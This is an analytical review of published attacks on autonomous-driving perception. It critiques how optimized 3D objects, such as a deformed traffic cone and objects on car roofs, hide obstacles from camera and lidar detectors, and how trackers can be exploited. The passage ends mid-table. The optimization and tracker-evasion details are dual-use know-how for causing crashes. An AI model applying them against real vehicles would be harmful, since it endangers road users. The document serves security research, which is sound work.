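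The printed formulas for maximum and minimum height don't always work. The paper multiplies each point's height by its weight, then takes the largest result over the entire point cloud as the maximum and the smallest as the minimum. A point outside the cell has a weight of zero, so it contributes a height of zero instead of being excluded.

Whether this matters depends on where heights are measured from. In the lidar coordinates of the earlier examples, the sensor is at zero and the road is at −1.7 metres. If a cell contains three points of the cone at −1.6, −1.2 and −0.8 metres, the maximum should be −0.8, but the formula gives 0 because all the points elsewhere in the scene contribute zeros. The minimum is correctly −1.6. If heights are measured from the road, the same points are at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 metres, so the formula gives the correct maximum but a minimum of 0 instead of 0.1.

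Considering only the points inside the cell would solve the problem. Neither the paper's table of settings nor the instructions for its code mention such a restriction, so the mistake could be in the printed formula or in the program itself. For Apollo, only the maximum matters, because the eight features that Cao, Xiao and colleagues list for Apollo 2.0 do not include minimum height. The features are the maximum and mean height, the mean intensity, the intensity of the highest point, the count, the occupancy, and the cell's direction and distance from the sensor.

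That list shows a second mismatch. Apollo's maximum-intensity feature is the intensity of the highest point in the cell, but the MSF-ADV paper replaces height with intensity in its formula, which gives the strongest echo in the cell. If the highest point has an intensity of 10 and a lower one has 80, Apollo's feature is 10 and the formula gives 80.

The 2019 paper uses a different formula for maximum height. It divides the space above each ground cell into layers, numbers them from 1 upwards, and takes the highest occupied layer. Empty layers contribute zeros, which don't affect the maximum because every layer number is positive. The thickness of the layers limits the precision of the result. With trilinear weights, the result can also be one layer too high, because a point in the upper half of its layer has some weight in the layer above.

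If the MSF-ADV program contains the error, it would have given the optimization misleading gradients and weakened the attack. The error can't explain the simulated crashes, because Apollo ran its own preprocessing in those tests.

### What the loss measures

For rule-based fusion, the detection loss in MSF-ADV is the sum of the camera and lidar networks' confidences. The loss leaves out the rule that merges the two networks' lists of detected objects, because the attack aims to keep the cone off both lists. This also avoids having to differentiate the rule, which has no useful gradient.

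But a low sum doesn't guarantee that both detectors miss the cone. Suppose each detector reports an object above a score of 0.5. Two scores of 0.45 add up to 0.9, and both detectors miss the cone. Scores of 0.7 and 0.1 add up to only 0.8, but one detector still finds it. Minimizing the sum may therefore lead to the second shape, which fails, instead of the first. The success rates already account for this, because the team counted a success only when both detectors missed the object.

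With learned fusion there is only one set of scores, so the loss can use the detector's final output. The difficulty is that the detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one car before it selects the best. If the attack suppresses only the top box, the next one takes its place. Tu, Li and colleagues therefore add up a penalty over all the relevant boxes:

*L* = Σ −IoU(*b*, *b*\*) log(1 − *s*).

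Here *b* is a proposed box, *s* is its score and *b*\* is the car's true box. A box is relevant if it overlaps the true box and has a score above 0.1.

A box with a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 contributes 1.84 to the loss, while a box with a score of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.3 contributes 0.21. Lowering the score by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.55 for the first box and by about 0.055 for the second. The optimization therefore concentrates on confident, well-placed boxes, which are the most likely to survive as detections.

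Tu, Li and colleagues add a second term to the loss that raises the scores of boxes where there is no car, so the same object is optimized both to hide the car carrying it and to create false obstacles. Abdelfattah and colleagues use nearly the same loss against EPNet, but they leave out the false-obstacle term and average over the boxes instead of summing. Averaging makes a car that attracts 50 proposals count about as much as one that attracts five, whereas summing would give it more weight.

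The loss could reward pushing the boxes out of place instead of lowering their scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025 on detectors that use only lidar. Against PointPillars, losses aimed at the scores reduced bird's-eye-view average precision by 23% to 26%, and losses aimed at the boxes' positions reduced it by about 16%. Against Voxel R-CNN, the choice made almost no difference. No loss was best in every case, which suggests that some published success rates reflect a poor match between loss and detector as well as the detector's robustness.

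The cascaded Frustum-PointNet needs two losses, since its image network and its lidar networks work separately. Abdelfattah and colleagues optimize the shape first. One of the lidar networks gives every point in the wedge a score for belonging to the car, and the loss is

*L* = −log(1 − *m*) × IoU,

where *m* is the highest of those scores and IoU compares the predicted box with the true one. During this stage they draw the wedge from the car's labelled rectangle, so the shape is computed as if the camera had found the car. They then fix the shape and optimize the colours to lower the scores of YOLOv3, the image network.

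The camera therefore has no influence on the shape in this attack, even where a bulge would usefully change the object's outline in the image. Optimizing shape and colour together, as in the EPNet attack, might have produced a more effective object.

### Keeping the shape smooth and small

Without a smoothness term, the optimization can produce spikes and folds that printers could not reproduce well. All three joint studies from 2021 use a Laplacian penalty, which compares each vertex with its neighbours, but they apply it to different things.

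In the two roof studies, the penalty is the squared distance between a vertex and the average position of its neighbours, summed over the mesh. A vertex three centimetres from that average adds nine square centimetres to the penalty, and a vertex one centimetre away adds one, so a single tall spike adds much more than several low bumps.

This would be a poor choice for a traffic cone, because the cone's own tip and the edges of its base would count as faults. The MSF-ADV penalty compares displacements instead:

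*L*ᵣ = Σ ‖Δ*v*ᵢ − Δ*v*ⱼ‖² + *β*(lowest point of *S*′ − lowest point of *S*)².

The sum runs over pairs of neighbouring vertices *i* and *j*, and Δ*v* is how far a vertex has moved. If two neighbours both move two centimetres outwards, the penalty is zero. If one moves two centimetres outwards and the other two centimetres inwards, the difference is four centimetres and the penalty is 16. The second term keeps the cone from sinking into the road and, because it is squared, also discourages it from floating. This term seems to have mattered little, since raising or lowering *β* tenfold left the success rate at 100%. Raising *λ*, which scales the whole penalty, tenfold reduced the rate to 65%.

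Smoothing reduced the share of the mesh's triangles that cut through other triangles from 89% to 14%, and the attack still succeeded every time. Simplifying the mesh afterwards brought the share below 1%, but the attack's success rate fell to 92% because simplification moves vertices away from their optimized positions.

The paper also reports that all its cones are printable, according to a commercial checking program and a test of whether the mesh is watertight. This is weak evidence, because the program accepted even the cones without smoothing, and the watertight test could hardly fail, since moving vertices without changing their connections doesn't open holes.

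Unlike the two-centimetre limit on the cone, a limit on size lets the object take any shape that fits inside a box, so it needn't look like anything a driver would recognise. Tu, Li and colleagues keep every vertex within 80 centimetres of the object's centre along each horizontal axis and 50 centimetres vertically. Their object can be up to 1.6 metres long and wide and one metre high, and a larger limit made the attack stronger. Abdelfattah and colleagues allow 80 centimetres in every direction for Frustum-PointNet, and 120 by 120 by 80 centimetres for EPNet, which processes the whole scene rather than a narrow wedge. Projected gradient descent enforces these limits too, by moving any vertex that leaves the box back to its side.

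Cheng and colleagues argue that size limits and Laplacian smoothing don't adequately capture whether an object could physically exist. The MSF-ADV figures support this. In a smoothed cone that stayed within its limits, one in seven triangles still passed through another, which can't happen on a solid object's surface. Cheng and colleagues call for better constraints that remain differentiable. For now, feasibility has to be checked after the optimization or by printing the object.

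### Changing colour as well as shape

Abdelfattah and colleagues measured how much colour helps by optimizing shape and colour separately and then together. The table gives their attack success rates.

| Object on the roof | Frustum-PointNet (cascaded) | EPNet (learned fusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey ball | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Computed shape only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed colour only, on a ball | 42.8% | 48.6% |
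| Computed shape and colour | 55.6% | 63.2% |

Against EPNet, the computed shape alone was hardly better than the grey ball, while the computed colours alone hid almost half the cars. Yet shape and colour together hid 15 percentage points more than colour alone, perhaps because the lidar evidence matters more once the image features are corrupted. Part of the gain may also simply come from a larger painted surface, since the ball was 80 centimetres wide and the object with a computed shape could grow to 120.

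The cascaded column is harder to interpret. The researchers put the shape-only object only into the point cloud and the colour-only object only into the image, whereas a real object would appear in both. Also, the grey ball's result was 24.4%, so the computed shape accounts for only about ten percentage points.

Tu, Li and colleagues ran a similar test, but they always rendered the object for both sensors and switched off the gradient from one of them. On KITTI, the object hid 8.0% of cars with only the lidar gradient, 26.1% with only the image gradient and 32.8% with both, compared with 5.7% for random meshes. The lidar gradient can change only the shape, because colour doesn't affect the simulated laser points. The image gradient changes both shape and colour, so the 26.1% can't be attributed to colour alone. Despite this difference, both studies suggest that the image is the easier input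 to attack.

Optimizing colour isn't always necessary. A cone with ordinary colours, and shape changes limited to two centimetres, went undetected by both of Apollo's detectors in every simulated scene. But the cone has to hide only itself, and its surface provides nearly all the evidence that it is there, whereas an object on a roof has to hide a whole car whose pixels and laser points the attacker doesn't control. The detectors and training methods also differ, so these results don't show how much optimizing the cone's colour would help.

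The MSF-ADV team kept the cone's ordinary colours partly so that it would stay inconspicuous. In their survey, about 60% of 105 participants accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, roughly as many as accepted the ordinary one. About 40% rejected even the ordinary cone, which suggests that the rendering looked artificial and that the survey isn't very sensitive. A coloured object may be less suspicious on a car roof than on the road, but Abdelfattah and colleagues list making theirs less conspicuous as future work. They propose starting from things that cars often carry, such as kayaks or suitcases, and using only natural colours.

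Colours are also hard to print accurately. Even if the print were perfect, the camera would still have to record the colours, in any daylight, roughly as they appeared in the simulation.

### One scene or many

An object optimized for a single position may rely on an accident of that position, such as three laser beams that happen to land in one cell. Expectation over transformation (EoT) counters this by minimizing the average loss over many placements, which is the E in the optimization problem. The program can't compute the average over infinitely many placements, so it estimates it from random samples:

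E[*L*(*t*(*S*′))] ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*tₖ*(*S*′)),

where *t*₁ to *tₙ* are the sampled placements.

Suppose one shape has a loss of 0.1 at seven metres and 0.9 at 15, while another has 0.3 at both. The first is better at seven metres, but its average loss over the two distances is 0.5, so optimizing with EoT selects the second. In the MSF-ADV experiments, EoT raised average success over a range of distances from about 80% to more than 95%.

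EoT in MSF-ADV changes the cone's position and heading but not the scene around it. The released code takes one point cloud and one image per run, and the paper counts rounds separately for each scene. The 100% success rate therefore seems to mean that the method found a suitable cone for each of 100 scenes, not that one cone worked in all of them. This fits the paper's threat model, in which the attacker records the chosen road beforehand. The success rate is much less evidence that a cone would work on a different road, or on the same road after the parked cars have changed.

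The roof studies optimize a single object for a whole dataset, which they call a universal attack. The formula is much the same, but it averages over scenes and cars instead of placements of one object in one scene. At each step the program puts the current object on cars from the training data, computes the loss and adjusts the mesh slightly. If a bulge helps hide one car but exposes another, the two corrections tend to cancel out, so only changes that help on many cars accumulate.

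Abdelfattah and colleagues optimized their objects on 3,712 KITTI samples and measured a 63.2% success rate against EPNet on 3,769 others. This is lower than the cone's 100%, but the test was harder in that it used scenes left out of the optimization.

A universal object optimized on one dataset can work less well on another. Tu, Li and colleagues optimized an object on KITTI, then tested it on XENITH, a dataset recorded by self-driving cars in North American cities. The share of cars it hid fell from 32.8% to 14.2%. They suspect that differences in image resolution and sensor hardware contributed to the drop.

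## Obstacles placed on the road

Cao and colleagues computed a new shape for each road obstacle scene, which is easier than making one object that works across scenes. Their attack almost never failed, but the strength of that result depends on how they chose the scenes and how often the detectors would also have missed an object with ordinary damage.

### Objects, detectors and scenes

The experiments used three objects: the metre-high traffic cone, a bench about 1.5 metres long and a toy car of about 1.6 metres that a child can sit in. The team avoided full-size cars because they are much harder to print and put in place. Most experiments used the cone because it is the most common of the three on real roads.

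Apollo and Autoware.AI both let engineers combine different camera and lidar networks, so the team could test four pairs. The two camera networks were Apollo 5.5's own and YOLOv3, which comes with Autoware.AI. Because Autoware.AI includes the same lidar network as Apollo, the team took one lidar network from Apollo 5.5, the latest version at the time, and the other from the older Apollo 2.5. The newer lidar network has 44% more layers and 65% more trainable parameters.

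A camera network can detect only the kinds of object it was trained to recognize, so the team tested the cone on the pairs that used Apollo's camera network, the bench on the pairs that used YOLOv3, and the toy car on all four pairs.

For each object, the researchers picked 100 KITTI frames in which the detectors always found the ordinary version, and placed the object seven metres ahead. Without this screening, they would have counted some scenes as successes even though the detectors miss ordinary cones there too. But the success rates describe only scenes that passed the screening, and the paper doesn't report how many failed it. If Apollo's networks struggled with many KITTI frames, they may have barely detected the ordinary cone in some of the frames that passed, which would make those detections easy to defeat.

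The paper also does not specify whether both detectors had to find the ordinary object or just one. In its defence experiments, one was enough. If the same rule applied here, the attack may have had to fool only one detector in some scenes.

The rule for success is clearer, because both detectors had to miss the altered object. The team describes the resulting success rate as a lower bound for any real car that uses rules to merge the two detectors' lists of detected objects. For example, if a car's software ignores anything that only the camera has found, the car would miss an object that hides from the lidar network alone, although the study counts that as a failed attack.

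### Success rates

| Lidar network | Camera network | Cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLOv3 | – | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLOv3 | – | 100% | 97% |

Altogether, 777 of 800 attempts succeeded, and all 23 failures involved the toy car. Cao and colleagues point out that cars are common in the training data of such networks, which probably makes them harder to hide. The toy car is also the largest of the three objects, so the two-centimetre limit allows less change relative to its size. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

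The team concludes that the newest Apollo pair is the most robust of the four, but the evidence is thin. With 100 scenes, a measured rate of 91% is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 96%, and a measured rate of 97% with a true rate of about 91% to 99%. Still, replacing the newer lidar network with the older one raised the toy car's rate by four or five percentage points with either camera network, while changing the camera network changed the rate by only one or two. The lidar network may therefore have mattered more.

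The limit on how far vertices can move affects the success rate more than the choice of detector does. Against the newest Apollo pair, tightening the limit from two centimetres to half a centimetre cut the cone's success rate to 76%. At this smallest limit, no vertex can move more than 0.9 centimetres in any direction. For a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a half-centimetre sideways shift seven metres away is half a pixel.

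It is surprising that such a small change hides a metre-high object from a camera network in three out of four scenes. The object's outline hardly changes, so the effect in the image presumably comes from shading, since tiny movements of neighbouring vertices can still tilt a small triangle noticeably. The small size of the change also raises a doubt about the simulation, because if a real lidar's distance readings fluctuate by a centimetre or so, much of a half-centimetre pattern could disappear in the noise.

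(The paper's averages for these movements don't quite fit together. A vertex that moves 1.38 centimetres in total along the three axes must end up at least 0.8 centimetres from where it started, but the paper gives an average distance of 0.54. The averages for the larger limits conflict in the same way, by 4% and 8%. The limits themselves are the safer guide to how much the cones changed.)

### Random dents and genetic search

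The amount of deformation alone can't explain why the optimized cones went undetected. To test this, the team moved every vertex of an ordinary cone at random, drawing each movement from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.1 centimetres. The vertices moved 3.35 centimetres on average, about as far as in the optimized cones, but only 8% of the random cones went undetected by both networks, compared with 100% of the optimized ones.

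The comparison favours the random cones in one respect, because the optimized cones could move at most two centimetres and the random cones had no limit. About a third of the random cones' individual movements were larger than two centimetres, and the largest was 10.3 centimetres.

In another respect, the random-noise control is too weak a test of the attack. Random noise moves each vertex independently, so the movements largely cancel out over a patch of surface, and the cone becomes rougher but keeps its overall shape. The smoothness penalty in MSF-ADV instead encourages neighbouring vertices to move together. A closer control would have been a cone with a few broad random dents, or one that was two centimetres thinner all round, but the paper includes neither. It does report that Apollo's newest pair correctly detected two cones with ordinary breakage, which the team had made for its user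 study. That result helps, but two shapes are a small sample.

The other baseline was a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of 50 candidate shapes and produces new candidates by combining and mutating the better ones. It had the same objective and two-centimetre limit as MSF-ADV, but could use only the scores, not the gradients. The comparison therefore isolates the value of the differentiable simulation, including soft point inclusion. After 2,000 candidates per scene, twice as many as MSF-ADV needed, the genetic algorithm had succeeded in 9% of scenes. MSF-ADV reached the same average score after 133 rounds.

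The gradients clearly helped a lot, but 9% is probably a poor estimate of what an attacker could do without them. With a population of 50, 2,000 candidates amount to about 40 generations, which isn't many for a search over every coordinate of a mesh. The resulting cones also look barely optimized. Their vertices moved 1.84 centimetres on average, close to the 1.92 centimetres expected if they were placed at random within the permitted range, whereas MSF-ADV pushed most vertices close to the corners of that range. On the project page, Cao and colleagues say the search ran for about four hours and more time could raise its success rate. A search that varied a few large dents instead of every vertex might do better still, though nobody seems to have tried it on these detectors.

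### Transfer between detector pairs

The team also tried transfer attacks, designing toy cars to fool one pair of networks and testing them on the others. On average, about 75% of these attacks succeeded. The team used the toy car because it was the only object that all four pairs could recognise, so they had no comparable figure for the cone or the bench from these experiments.

The average success rate is less encouraging for an attacker than it looks, because the pairs of networks overlap. Each of the four pairs shares its lidar network with one other pair and its camera network with another, so only one of the other three is entirely different. If the team tried every combination, the attacker already had full knowledge of one of the target's two networks in eight of the 12 transfers. For example, if those eight succeeded 85% of the time and the other four 55% of the time, the average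 would be 75%, but the relevant figure for a car with unknown software would be 55%. The paper doesn't break the average down, so the real figure for such a car could be higher or lower than 55%.

Even the entirely different pairs have much in common, since both lidar networks come from Apollo. Transfer can be far worse between detectors with less in common. For example, the roof object of Tu, Ren and colleagues hid cars from PIXOR but rarely from PointPillars. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that results from only two driving systems may not be enough for any general conclusion.

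### How suspicious the cone looked

The attack requires an object that people would leave alone, so the team recruited 105 people with driving experience on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They judged pictures of four red cones: the ordinary one, the optimized one and the two with ordinary breakage. The team rendered each cone into two KITTI photographs, once near the car and once farther away.

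Participants first judged whether the red object in each picture was a valid traffic cone. The ordinary and optimized cones both scored around 60%, and the broken ones scored lower. Participants then chose the cone with the most anomalous shape, or answered that there was no anomaly. The most popular answers were one of the broken cones and "no anomaly". The optimized cone was always the least popular answer, so it attracted no more suspicion than the ordinary one.

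This is decent evidence that the alteration isn't glaring, but it doesn't show that the two cones look equally normal. If someone rejected both cones because they looked pasted in, those answers don't show whether the dents were noticeable. With 105 participants, a result near 60% also has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the cones.

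Distance also makes the dents harder to see. With the 700-pixel camera, a three-centimetre dent is three pixels wide at seven metres and about one pixel wide at 20 metres. A driver going past might see little more detail than that. A road worker or pedestrian standing beside the cone would see much more, but the survey didn't test close-up views.

The team also measured similarity with LPIPS, a score that compares two pictures using the internal features of a neural network, with zero meaning identical. Pictures with the ordinary object and pictures with the altered one differed by 0.10 on average, which the team considers about as low as for good image-restoration software. But the comparison covers the whole driving scene, and at seven metres the cone takes up roughly 1% of it. The rest of the picture doesn't change, so a low score was likely from the start, which makes the survey better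 evidence.

### Other scenes and newer detectors

The paper doesn't report computing a cone in one KITTI frame and trying it in the other 99, which would have shown how closely a cone depends on its scene. Two results hint that the dependence isn't total. The survey appears to have used one optimized shape in both photographs, and Apollo missed it. In the team's collision simulation, a cone from the KITTI experiments also went undetected on a road in a different simulator. Neither result gives a success rate over many unfamiliar scenes.

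The attack assumes full access to the detectors, which is realistic for Apollo because its networks are public. For a commercial car, Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy or rent the vehicle and reverse-engineer its software, as researchers had done with Tesla's Autopilot. This would take considerable effort, and the experiments don't show how well the attack would work on the reverse-engineered software.

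The team argues on its project page that the method isn't specific to Apollo and Autoware.AI, since neural networks in general are sensitive to small changes in their input and tend to have difficulty with small objects. This is a good reason to expect that the method can be applied to other detectors, but it gives little indication of how often it would succeed. The toy car's results show that the success rate varies with the object. By May 2021 the team had notified 31 companies developing or testing self-driving cars. Nineteen had replied, and most of those were still investigating whether the attack affected them.

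The detectors are also old, dating from about 2020 and earlier. Repeating the study on newer ones should be feasible, because Cao and colleagues released their code and the original networks are available for comparison. Yet independent replications are hard to find. Guesmi and Shafique cite the success rate of over 90% in their 2024 survey but didn't test it themselves. Cheng and colleagues complain that physical attacks on lidar detectors in general are hard to reproduce, because few studies share their code or set-up and the hardware differs between laboratories. Their framework doesn't include a camera, so it can't be used to test whether the cone would still work.

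The closest thing to a replication is in *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested an adapted version of MSF-ADV. It hid a cone from one learned-fusion detector, DeepInteraction, in 72.5% of placements but from another, BEVFusion, in only 3.0%. *AdvMTO* computed one cone per detector instead of one per scene, which is a harder test for the attack, so the 3.0% doesn't show that BEVFusion would resist a cone made for a particular road.

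## Remaining undetected over successive frames

Almost all the success rates so far come from single frames, but a car records many frames as it approaches a cone. At 25 miles per hour, it gets from 35 metres away to 5 metres away in 2.7 seconds, which is 27 images and 27 point clouds if both sensors run at ten frames a second. The cone looks bigger in each successive image, and different laser beams hit it as the car gets closer. The software may also keep objects it detected a moment earlier. To cause a crash, the cone has to stay undetected until the car is too close to stop.

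### How trackers handle missed frames

Driving software passes its detections to a tracker, which links them across frames into a path for each obstacle. The planner uses these paths. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method for cameras. The tracker predicts where an obstacle will be in the next frame from its past position and speed, then looks for a detection that overlaps the prediction. It adds an obstacle only after the detector has found it in *H* consecutive frames, and drops it only after *R* consecutive frames without a match, where *H* and *R* are settings.

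For a camera running at 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of *H* = 6 and *R* = 60. With *R* = 60, an attack would have to succeed in every frame for two seconds to erase an obstacle that the car is already tracking. They put the required success rate at over 98%. If each frame is an independent trial, even a 98% success rate would produce 60 successes in a row only about 30% of the time. Some systems drop undetected obstacles sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives *H* = 4 and *R* = 6 for Apollo, and *H* = 3 and *R* = 5 for Autoware.AI.

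*R* protects only obstacles that the tracker already has. If the detectors have missed a cone from the start, *H* helps the attacker. If they find the cone in a random 4% of frames, they will almost never detect it four times in a row, and the tracker will ignore the isolated detections. But if the detections cluster at one distance, they could start a track. At 25 miles per hour and ten frames a second, four frames span about 3.4 metres of road, so one short stretch where the cone is visible could be enough.

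Wang and colleagues showed, for cameras only, that an average success rate can be misleading. They printed stop signs from three published attacks, filmed them at distances from 45 metres to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them. They then simulated a car whose software missed the sign at the measured rates. The best attack had a success rate of 71.2% against one detector, yet none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at speeds where it reliably stopped for an ordinary sign. The 71.2% was an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest ranges that detector couldn't find an ordinary sign either. At closer range, it found the altered sign often enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

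When the team optimized the signs for the distances just before the car has to brake, the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from zero to about 70% on average. (The simulation dropped each detection independently. Real misses probably cluster, which makes long gaps more likely, so the zeros may overstate the protection.)

An attacker can also exploit the tracker. Jia and colleagues' attack shifts the detected box for a few frames, so that the tracker infers a false speed and loses the real obstacle. Three frames were nearly always enough, whereas hiding the obstacle for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) argues that researchers need to evaluate camera attacks systematically at the tracking level.

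### The cone at distances from 5 to 35 metres

Cao and colleagues tested whether the MSF-ADV cone stays undetected as its distance changes, though they didn't measure tracking separately. They used the newest Apollo pair and the same 100 KITTI scenes as before. In each scene, they tried 20 random positions in each of three distance ranges, all within ten centimetres of the lane's centre.

| Distance | Without EoT | With EoT |
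|---|---|---|
| 5–15 m | 80.3% | 96.3% |
| 15–25 m | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| 25–35 m | 79.9% | 96.6% |

EoT, which optimizes the cone over many placements instead of one, raises the average success rate from 79.8% to 96.1%, or about 16 percentage points. The paper reports this as a 20.5% improvement, which is the relative gain.

The success rates are high at every distance, as an attacker needs. But an average of 96% could mean that 96 cones in 100 are never detected and four always are, or that every cone is detected at 4% of positions. In the second case, a cone would go undetected through 27 independent frames only a third of the time. Apollo's tracker would probably ignore an occasional detection, but the paper doesn't report whether the detections cluster.

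The long-range figures may also overstate the attack's success, because the team probably screened the scenes with ordinary cones at seven metres. At 35 metres, a metre-high cone is only 20 pixels tall in an image from a camera with a 700-pixel focal length. If Apollo misses some ordinary cones at that distance, those misses would count as successes for the attack. Oddly, the cones made without EoT did as well at 30 metres as at 10.

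These tests also do not show a real approach. The team moved the cone through a single recorded frame, so the parked cars and trees around it never came closer. The tested distances were the same ones used in the optimization.

The distances that matter depend on how hard the car can brake. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. Cao and colleagues give a stopping distance of seven metres at 25 miles per hour, which implies a very hard stop, at about 9 metres per second squared. Wang and colleagues use 6.0 as a car's maximum deceleration and 3.4 as a safe value, which give about 10 and 18 metres at the same speed. On those figures, the cone has to fool the detectors from farther away than the single-frame experiments suggest, so the test over three ranges is more relevant, despite its faults.

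### The collision simulation

Cao and colleagues then tested the complete driving system. They put the cone in the centre of a single-lane road in the LGSVL simulator and had Apollo 5.0 drive along it at 30 kilometres per hour. Apollo 5.0 uses the same camera and lidar networks as Apollo 5.5, so they could reuse a cone from the KITTI experiments. According to their project page, the prediction, planning and control modules were all running, and the simulated car was a Lincoln MKZ.

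The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary cone in none of 100. Both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, according to the logs, so there was no detection to track. In the project's video, the car detects the ordinary cone at the eighth second and has stopped by the thirteenth. Braking evenly from 30 kilometres per hour to a stop in five seconds takes about 21 metres, so Apollo probably detected the ordinary cone from at least that far away.

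This is the best evidence that the attack can keep working throughout a car's approach, but it covers very few conditions. The runs differed only through randomness in the simulator and delayed or lost sensor messages, so the team in effect tested one cone on one road at one speed 100 times. The road had a single lane, so the runs included no lane changes or traffic alongside. The team doesn't mention any other vehicles, although a car in front could hide the cone until late or reveal the danger by swerving. On a sharp bend, the car would see the cone from angles outside the five degrees either way used in the optimization.

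The test also left out a separate emergency brake, which might use radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues reply that such brakes fail 60% of the time in popular cars, and that a car that does stop suddenly may be hit from behind. The risk of a rear collision is a fair point, but the 60% figure is weak support here because the article they cite for it is, judging by its headline, about pedestrians. Cao and colleagues didn't try the attack on a real self-driving car because of the cost and the danger.

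### Detectors that take in past frames

The Apollo networks in these experiments process one image and one point cloud at a time, so only the tracker could retain information about the cone from earlier frames. Some newer detectors also use past frames. BEVFusion combines six camera images with the current lidar sweep and the nine before it, and DeepInteraction uses ten past sweeps. BEVFormer, which doesn't use lidar, builds a bird's-eye view from six cameras and carries it forward from frame to frame. Cui and colleagues attacked all three with their method, AdvMTO, but only the results on BEVFusion and DeepInteraction are relevant to fooling camera and lidar together.

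Their concern is that old readings of the cone could give it away even if the current ones don't. AdvMTO therefore inserts the same cone into the past frames as well, fixed to one spot on the road while the recorded car moves towards it. (*SABER* (2025) also places an object in the scene, but to make detectors miss other vehicles.)

The cone consists of 15,819 surfels instead of triangles. Each surfel is a flat disc with a position, two widths, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. To draw the cone in an image, the program blends the discs with the recorded background. It alters only the front camera's image, out of six. That is reasonable for a cone a few metres straight ahead, but if only a side camera could see the cone in an earlier frame, BEVFormer's memory receives an image without it.

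For the lidar, the program calculates where the cone was relative to the car during each sweep and generates new points for that position. Suppose the car is moving at ten metres per second and the cone is now 6.5 metres away, so a quarter of a second ago it was nine metres away. The simulated lidar has 32 beams about 1.3 degrees apart, so six or seven hit a metre-high cone at 6.5 metres, but only four or five at nine. Copying the current points into the old sweep would give it too many rows of points. The detector's own software then shifts the old points to match the car's current position, as it would with real data. The simulation also adds noise of about two centimetres to the distances and drops some returns at random, which makes it more realistic in that respect than the simulators of 2021.

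### Optimizing through the memory

For each detector, AdvMTO starts with the cone's colour. On a scale from 0 to 1, each colour value can change by at most 0.08 against BEVFormer and 0.40 against the two fusion detectors. The second limit is loose, since a value of 0.5 could become anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Penalties also keep the colours near those of an ordinary cone, keep the white band fairly white and discourage abrupt changes between neighbouring discs.

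With BEVFormer, the colour affects the current score by two routes, because the cone also appeared in the images that formed the memory. The memory after frame *j* is

*h*ⱼ = Φ(*h*ⱼ₋₁, *X*ⱼ),

where *X*ⱼ is the set of camera images and Φ is the network's update. The program works backwards from the current score through each of these updates, 17 to 22 frames in all, and adds up the effects. Suppose that darkening one disc would lower the score by 0.02 through the current image but raise it by 0.03 through the memory. A program that looked only at the current image would darken the disc and make the cone easier to detect.

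The second step, used only for the fusion detectors, changes the cone's shape. Parts of the lidar simulation have no usable derivative, so the program tries 12 preset deformations instead of using gradients. These combine two sizes, three sides of the cone and two widths. Each moves some of the discs by up to ten centimetres at right angles to the surface and leaves the base unchanged. The team chose the deformation that worked best on validation scenes and kept it fixed for the test. With only 12 candidates, a better shape may well exist.

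### Results on three detectors

The tests use nuScenes, a public dataset with synchronized cameras and lidar. The team put an ordinary cone 6.5 metres ahead of the car in 450 test placements and kept the 181 (40%) in which all three detectors gave it a score of at least 0.3. The attack succeeds if the altered cone's score falls below 0.3. Excluding the other 60% makes the test fairer, but the results cover only the placements where the ordinary cone was easiest to detect.

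The table sets AdvMTO's success rates beside those of Cui and colleagues' adapted MSF-ADV, on placements where both methods' ordinary cones were detectable.

| Detector | Adapted MSF-ADV, shape | AdvMTO, colour | AdvMTO, shape | AdvMTO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction (camera and lidar) | 72.5% | 100% | 33.8% | 100% |
| BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | 3.0% | 22.9% | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 41.9% | 85.5% | – | – |

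The combined attack lowers the average score from 0.54 to 0.02 on DeepInteraction and from 0.44 to 0.18 on BEVFusion. BEVFusion is harder to fool, even though its score without the attack was closer to the threshold.

AdvMTO has the higher rate in every row, but most of its advantage comes from changing the colours, which MSF-ADV keeps fixed. When both methods change only the shape, each has the higher rate on one fusion detector. The adapted MSF-ADV's 3.0% on BEVFusion may be due to too little optimization, since it had 133 updates to find one shape for many scenes, whereas the original cone took about 1,000 rounds for a single scene. A tight limit on shape changes doesn't explain the result, because the adapted version could move a vertex by up to 20 centimetres along each axis, ten times the limit in the original experiments.

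The team had a good control for colour, using cones with random colour changes that altered the picture about as much as the adversarial colours did. On all three detectors, these cones scored slightly higher than the ordinary cone. The team had no such control for shape, so it isn't clear how much of the 60.2% on BEVFusion any bulge of that size would have achieved.

Cui and colleagues also tested the fusion detectors with the altered cone in one sensor's data and the ordinary cone in the other's. On DeepInteraction, the attack succeeded in all 181 placements with the altered image alone, and in 51 with the altered point clouds alone. On BEVFusion, it succeeded in 44 of 180 placements with the image alone, 116 with the point clouds alone, and 148 with both. AdvMTO can therefore fool DeepInteraction through the camera alone, and BEVFusion is the only one of the three detectors on which the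 joint attack makes much difference. The point clouds were the easier input to attack on BEVFusion, whereas the image was easier in the two roof studies of 2021.

### How much the past frames matter

To test the effect of the lidar history, the team kept an ordinary cone and an altered cone fixed and changed only how the program filled BEVFusion's past sweeps.

| Cone's points in past sweeps | Ordinary cone's score | Altered cone's score | Attack success |
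|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.191 | 77.9% |
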